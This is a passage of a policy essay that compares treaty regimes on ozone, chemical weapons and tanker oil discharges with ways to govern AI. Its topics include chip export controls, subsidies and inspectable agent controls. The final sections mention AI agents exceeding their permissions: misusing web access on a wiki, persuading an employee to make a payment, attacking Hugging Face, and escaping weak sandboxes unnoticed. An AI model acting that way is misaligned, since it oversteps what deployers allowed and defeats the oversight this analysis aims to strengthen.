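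Some of the other evidence is weaker. Downs and colleagues say most cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, but world production of the main CFCs peaked only around the time it was signed. They also accept that the 1987 missile treaty and later cuts in nuclear weapons were deep and had little formal enforcement. They attribute this to the political changes that ended the Soviet Union. That explanation is plausible but makes their theory harder to test.

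The managerial school can reply that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. If negotiations change what governments want, a rule that looks easy afterwards may have been a real change. Chayes and Chayes also argue that sanctions are costly and hard to organise, so a regime that depends on them may not get them. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties (2005)* adds, in a related debate, that a treaty can attract states that already intended to comply and still change what they do.

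Chayes and Chayes give one of the clearest examples of compliance without success. Members of the international whaling convention fully observed their quotas, but whale numbers collapsed because the quotas were too high. Kyoto had a similar weakness, since countries whose industry had collapsed could comply easily and those that could not comply could leave. The Washington treaty required more, and its members cheated. The managerial view does, however, help explain why most members kept to the biological weapons ban without inspectors.

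This debate also complicates the case for the three conditions, because, as Barrett points out, cheap restraint may not need a treaty. The conditions may therefore predict whether the harm will fall better than they predict how much a regime contributes to that fall. The end of leaded petrol is probably an example.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Restraint can succeed even with many producers, since the Mine Ban Treaty reduced harm from a weapon that almost anyone could make. It can also succeed when producers have no interest in complying, if governments can control the buyers, as they did with leaded petrol. Every member may comply even when detection is poor, but a very large violation can then go unnoticed.

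Of the three conditions, the availability of a substitute comes closest to being necessary. None of the nine regimes clearly reduced the harm without at least a partial substitute. But in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against ballistic missiles, and the limit lasted for 30 years although nothing else could shoot those missiles down. The threat of retaliation could be called a substitute for defence, but if the term is used that broadly, it is hard to imagine a case that would count against the condition.

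Nobody can tell from these cases whether the three conditions together are sufficient, because none of the nine regimes had all three in strong form from the start. The fur seal treaty came closest, and it lasted 30 years before relations between its members broke down. The conditions seem to make restraint more likely while governments want it, but they don't guarantee that governments will keep wanting it.

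More cases would help only up to a point. Three conditions with three scores each allow 27 combinations, and the nine cases cover at most eight of these. Vaynman and Volpe examine 29 episodes, but all of them concern weapons, and their theory is mainly about detection. A more convincing test would have one group of researchers score the conditions as they stood when each regime began, without knowing the outcome, and another group judge the outcomes separately.

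## Creating a missing condition through trade rules, funding and equipment standards

The fur seal treaty gave Canada and Japan an interest in complying by paying them in skins, and later regimes have also created conditions that were missing. Trade rules give a reluctant producer a reason to comply, because it loses customers if it stays out. Funding can make a substitute affordable, and an equipment standard replaces a rule that nobody can check with one that an inspector can verify.

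### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the Montreal Protocol's trade articles for the United States, explains their purpose in an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' recollections. Refrigerators that used CFCs were cheaper to make and needed thinner walls, so without the trade articles a country such as South Korea could have stayed out of the treaty and taken over the American market.

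The negotiators planned to restrict trade with non-members in three stages, covering first the chemicals, then products that contained them, and finally products made with them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. Experts found the last stage was not feasible, and members never adopted it. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was taking equivalent action, as Colombia did.

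Members of the Montreal Protocol never had to impose its trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that the threat was credible because restricting trade would have helped the members by keeping CFC production from moving abroad. Penalties under the Kyoto Protocol did not help the members that imposed them. Members could bar a violator from trading emission permits, but if the violator was a large seller, permit prices would rise for the members that bought them.

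A ban on trade between members and non-members also makes joining more attractive as membership grows. Suppose a country has 100 equal trading partners, saves 8 by staying out, and loses 0.2 for each partner on the other side of the ban. If 50 partners are members, its net payoff is −2 outside and −10 inside, so it stays out. If 90 are members, its payoff is −10 outside and −2 inside, so it joins. Joining becomes the better choice once more than 70 partners are members. The Montreal Protocol reduced the risk of moving first by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. South Korea, which had not attended the Montreal talks, joined in 1992.

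### Transfers under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with non-members. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, only to other members and only for permitted purposes, and both sides must notify the OPCW 30 days in advance. Since April 2000, members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, apart from some weak mixtures. Before a member exports a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-member, the recipient's government must certify that the buyer will use it only for purposes the convention permits.

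These rules helped win over the American chemical industry but not Egypt, Israel or North Korea, which stayed out for military reasons. Trade pressure works best on a country that wants the restricted thing mainly for commercial reasons. China and the United States want advanced AI for both commercial and military reasons.

### Chips, cloud services and markets

Each stage of the ozone restrictions has a rough counterpart in AI. A government can restrict exports of chips, or keep unbounded agents off its own market. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model. But customs officers cannot stop someone from downloading an open-weight model. Code written by an unbounded agent also looks like any other code, so a ban on products made with unbounded agents would be as impracticable as the one on circuit boards.

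Chips are the easiest of these to withhold, since few companies can make the best ones. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes using trade as leverage for an agreement to slow AI development. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten severe trade restrictions.

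Threatening to stop legal chip sales would achieve little by itself. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 Nvidia H200 chips have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

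Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so these estimates are uncertain, but several kinds of evidence suggest the trade is large. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces chips to Chinese universities. One firm in Thailand reportedly received servers that would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, although the whole country has only a few hundred.

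The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is more disputed. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers. During an audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them, though it later said it had located substantially all. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

The US government has begun to restrict Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips. Its export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule on remote access on 15 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. They also need licences for most sales of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

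Effective enforcement would make the threat much stronger. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, estimates that ending smuggling, unlicensed remote access and H200 sales would raise American compute in 2027 from six times to 12 times what Chinese firms can use. This roughly agrees with Grunewald's estimate, since halving China's compute would double the ratio. But by 2030 the ratio could be anywhere from five to 17, depending mostly on how many chips China makes itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China's drive for its own chip supply began long before the American controls.

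The bigger difficulty is that the United States would also have to promise to relax the controls. The ozone restrictions ended as soon as a country joined, because their only purpose was to make it join. Many supporters of chip controls want to keep China behind even if it signs an agreement. Some, including Anthropic, rely on the controls to slow China so that American companies can slow down too. China would have little reason to accept limits if it expected the controls to stay. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* would permit sales but preserve a fixed American advantage in compute. That would leave China close to the permanent second place that Salib expects it to refuse.

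American policy has also changed too often for its threats or promises to be convincing. According to Carnegie, the United States apparently received nothing in return for allowing H200 sales. On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that only older chips should go to China but that he would not mind if none did, while his officials discussed a broader deal with Beijing (The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026)). Rhodium expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing to either approach. This fits Barrett's general point that a punishment usually becomes less credible as it becomes more severe.

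Rented compute might be a better bargaining tool than chips. A buyer can keep using a chip for years after relations break down, whereas a cloud company can cut off or restore a customer's access in minutes. In one of Rhodium's scenarios, Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers, and the American lead falls to between three and five times by 2030. The United States would give up some of its lead in return for a threat it could repeat. But Beijing sees this possibility too, which is one reason it wants to depend on its own chips.

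Views differ on what China would agree to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as low. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more hopeful and recommends starting with shared definitions of urgent safety concerns. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thinks a sweeping agreement is unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst dangers is possible.

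Salib's approach seems most promising for an agreement on large training runs, because the United States could tell fairly well whether China was complying and restrict trade if it was not. The approach would work poorly for limits on agents, because American officials could not see how Chinese companies' agents behaved and so would not know when to restrict trade.

### Paying the extra costs

Poorer countries needed more than the threat of trade restrictions to join the ozone treaty. The original protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to cover their compliance costs. Richer countries pay into it according to the scale the UN uses for its budget. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined, and both soon did. Because the trade restrictions and the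 fund arrived at nearly the same time, it is hard to tell which did more to persuade them.

Barrett reports that contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007. For 2024 to 2026, members agreed on a budget of $965 million, much of it for replacing HFCs, which warm the climate but do not harm ozone.

The fund pays only the incremental cost, which is what a factory spends under the treaty minus what it would have spent anyway. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1.5 million of new equipment but would have spent $500,000 on replacements without the treaty. If its new refrigerant also costs $100,000 more a year and the fund covers two years of that, the grant is $1.2 million. The fund does not pay to convert factories built after July 1995, so nobody can profit by building a CFC factory and then asking for money to convert it.

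A scheme under the Kyoto Protocol lacked this safeguard. Makers of the refrigerant HCFC-22 earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product, and could sell the credits to companies in richer countries. Barrett cites a calculation by the legal scholar Michael Wara that some makers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to produce more of both gases. Dealing with HFC-23 directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion.

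Even well-designed payments must be backed by inspections. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. More than a decade later, illegal CFC-11 was coming from eastern China.

A fairly small subsidy could sometimes be enough to make limiting an AI agent worthwhile for its user. In the earlier example, a limit cost the user $20,000 a year but saved them only $18,000, because others would bear four-fifths of the damage from an accident. A subsidy of slightly more than $2,000 a year would cover the difference, and the limit would reduce other people's expected losses by $72,000.

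Excusing users of bounded agents from all liability would add little incentive to adopt the limit. That user expects to pay $20,000 a year in damages without the limit and $2,000 with it, so the relief would save them only $2,000 a year. The saving would be even smaller with a more effective limit, and victims of any remaining accidents would go uncompensated. Making users pay for all the damage they cause would be a stronger incentive and would cost the government nothing, though a small firm may not be able to pay for a large accident.

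Existing measures reward careful procedures more than limits on agents. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence against some claims if they substantially follow a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Governments can also encourage safeguards through their own purchasing. In April 2025 the White House told federal agencies to ensure human oversight and suitable fail-safes when they use AI for high-stakes decisions. But a large customer can also discourage limits, as the US government did when it dropped Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use.

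Limits on AI would be easier to reverse than the factory conversions the Multilateral Fund paid for. A factory that has replaced its machinery would have to spend money to go back to CFCs, while a deployer could take a subsidy and switch off the limits the same day. The fund also helped countries that could not afford to comply, whereas the leading AI developers can afford limits but fear falling behind. A subsidy would therefore have to be very large to change their minds.

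### Discharge limits and tank equipment on oil tankers

After delivering their cargo, oil tankers used to fill some of their empty tanks with seawater for stability and wash out others. The crews then pumped the oily water overboard before reaching port. According to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995), about 0.4% of the cargo clung to the tanks, so an average tanker lost some 400 tons of oil per voyage and the world's tankers discharged a million tons or more a year.

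The MARPOL convention on pollution from ships limited oil discharges and set equipment standards. Near coasts, discharged water had to leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a ship could release at most 60 litres of oil per mile, and its total for the voyage could not exceed one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity, or about seven tons for a ship that carried 100,000 tons. Large tankers also needed separate tanks for ballast water, a system for washing cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, or both, depending on when they were built.

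In theory, discharge limits looked better than a requirement for separate ballast tanks. If every captain had obeyed them, the limits would have ended nearly all oil pollution from tankers, and careful handling could save $17,000 of oil per voyage. Separate ballast tanks cost $5 million per ship and another $1,500 per voyage, with no benefit to the owner. Oil companies supported the limits. Most shipping states objected to the tanks but accepted them, largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

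Crews often broke the discharge limits, but owners nearly always installed the required equipment. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* reports "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule. By the end of 1991, more than 90% of the large tankers in each age group had the required equipment. The two rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and breaking either one could save money. Careful handling saved oil, but that oil often belonged to the cargo's owner, not the ship's. Comparing these rules is therefore much cleaner than comparing treaties on different subjects.

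Mitchell attributes the difference to how each rule was enforced:

- Violations were easier to see. An aircraft might spot a slick without being able to tell which ship had left it, but an inspector in any port could check for separate tanks.
- Penalties were more certain. Far from the coast, only the country where a ship was registered could prosecute it for an illegal discharge. Any port state could detain a ship that lacked the equipment, which cost the owner money every day.
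- Enforcement was cheaper for governments, because they could rely on existing inspections and on the private societies that already certified ships.
- The rule prevented violations instead of merely deterring them. A captain could decide to break the discharge limit on every voyage, but an owner without the equipment had to find a shipyard, a certifier and an insurer willing to go along with it.

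The evidence is more about compliance than about the condition of the sea. Discharges fell, but high oil prices after 1973 also gave owners a reason to waste less oil.

### Rules on what inspectors can check

A similar approach to AI agents would require controls that an inspector can examine, and would stop trying to regulate an agent's aims.

| Requirement | What an inspector checks | Laws and proposals |
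|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which tools, files and accounts the agent can reach | Singapore's voluntary framework of January 2026 recommends limiting them |
| Logs | Whether the system records its actions, and for how long | The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, normally kept for at least six months |
| Identifiers | Whether others can trace the agent to a responsible person or firm | NIST began work on agent identity in early 2026; some payment companies have voluntary schemes |
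| Stop control | Whether an order to halt works, and how quickly | The AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems; California's governor vetoed a broader rule in 2024 |

These measures leave large gaps. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring and credit decisions, so many agents fall outside them. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027. The vetoed California bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not open-weight copies on other people's servers.

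Identifiers are the least familiar of the four. In a version that Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, a deployer could register an agent with a trusted issuer and receive a secret cryptographic key, which the agent would use to sign its requests. A bank or website could check the signature without learning the key, report any misconduct to the issuer, and refuse the agent if the issuer had withdrawn its registration. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had used identifiers, Hugging Face would have known at once whose they were.

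The comparison with tankers is weakest on that condition. A tanker has to enter a port to earn money, and inspectors may check it there. An agent that makes purchases has to deal with banks and shops, which can turn away agents without identifiers, so payment companies could play much the same role as ports. But an agent that breaks into a computer doesn't have to identify itself to anyone.

Tank equipment is also welded into the ship, while a deployer can change an agent's permissions by editing a file. An inspection would be more useful if a cloud provider enforced the permissions and the deployer could not change them without leaving a record. This would not work when someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

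### Agents that meet the standard and still exceed their limits

The main objection to equipment standards is that an agent can have approved permissions, complete logs and a working stop control, and still do things its deployer never intended. The OpenAI agents on the German wiki, for example, needed web access for their work and misused it. An agent that is allowed to send email but not make payments could persuade an employee to make one. The logs would show only permitted actions, and the stop control would help only if somebody realized it was needed.

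Ships have the same problem. Their engine rooms also produce oily waste, and they must carry a separator that removes the oil and a book that records each discharge. Some crews bypass the separator with a "magic pipe" and falsify the book. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to plead guilty and pay $40 million for illegal dumping and covering it up. One of its ships had been discharging waste illegally since 2005, even though it had the required equipment. A newly hired engineer reported the pipe in 2013.

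A modest rule can prevent more harm than an ambitious one if more people obey it. For illustration, suppose a rule on agents' aims would prevent all the harm if everyone obeyed it, but only 10% do because nobody can check. A rule on equipment might prevent only 40% of the harm where people obey it, but if 95% do, it prevents 38%, nearly four times as much. MARPOL's discharge limits were also a more complete solution on paper than its equipment standards.

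The choice of equipment also matters, because a separator works only if the crew uses it, whereas separate ballast tanks keep most of the water from touching the oil. Logs and identifiers for AI agents resemble the separator and its record book, since they help honest operators and make dishonest ones easier to investigate. Removing an agent's internet access is closer to separate tanks, because an agent with no connection could not have posted on a wiki, whatever it was trying to do. Regulators who want to prevent harm should therefore prioritize permissions enforced from outside the agent, though these also rule out the most useful work.

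This reply is weaker for agents than for ships. A ballast tank that met the standard in 1985 still kept oil and water apart ten years later. But a capable agent may look for a way around its permissions, and newer models have become better at escaping weak sandboxes unnoticed, so inspectors would have to test an agent's sandbox again with each new model.
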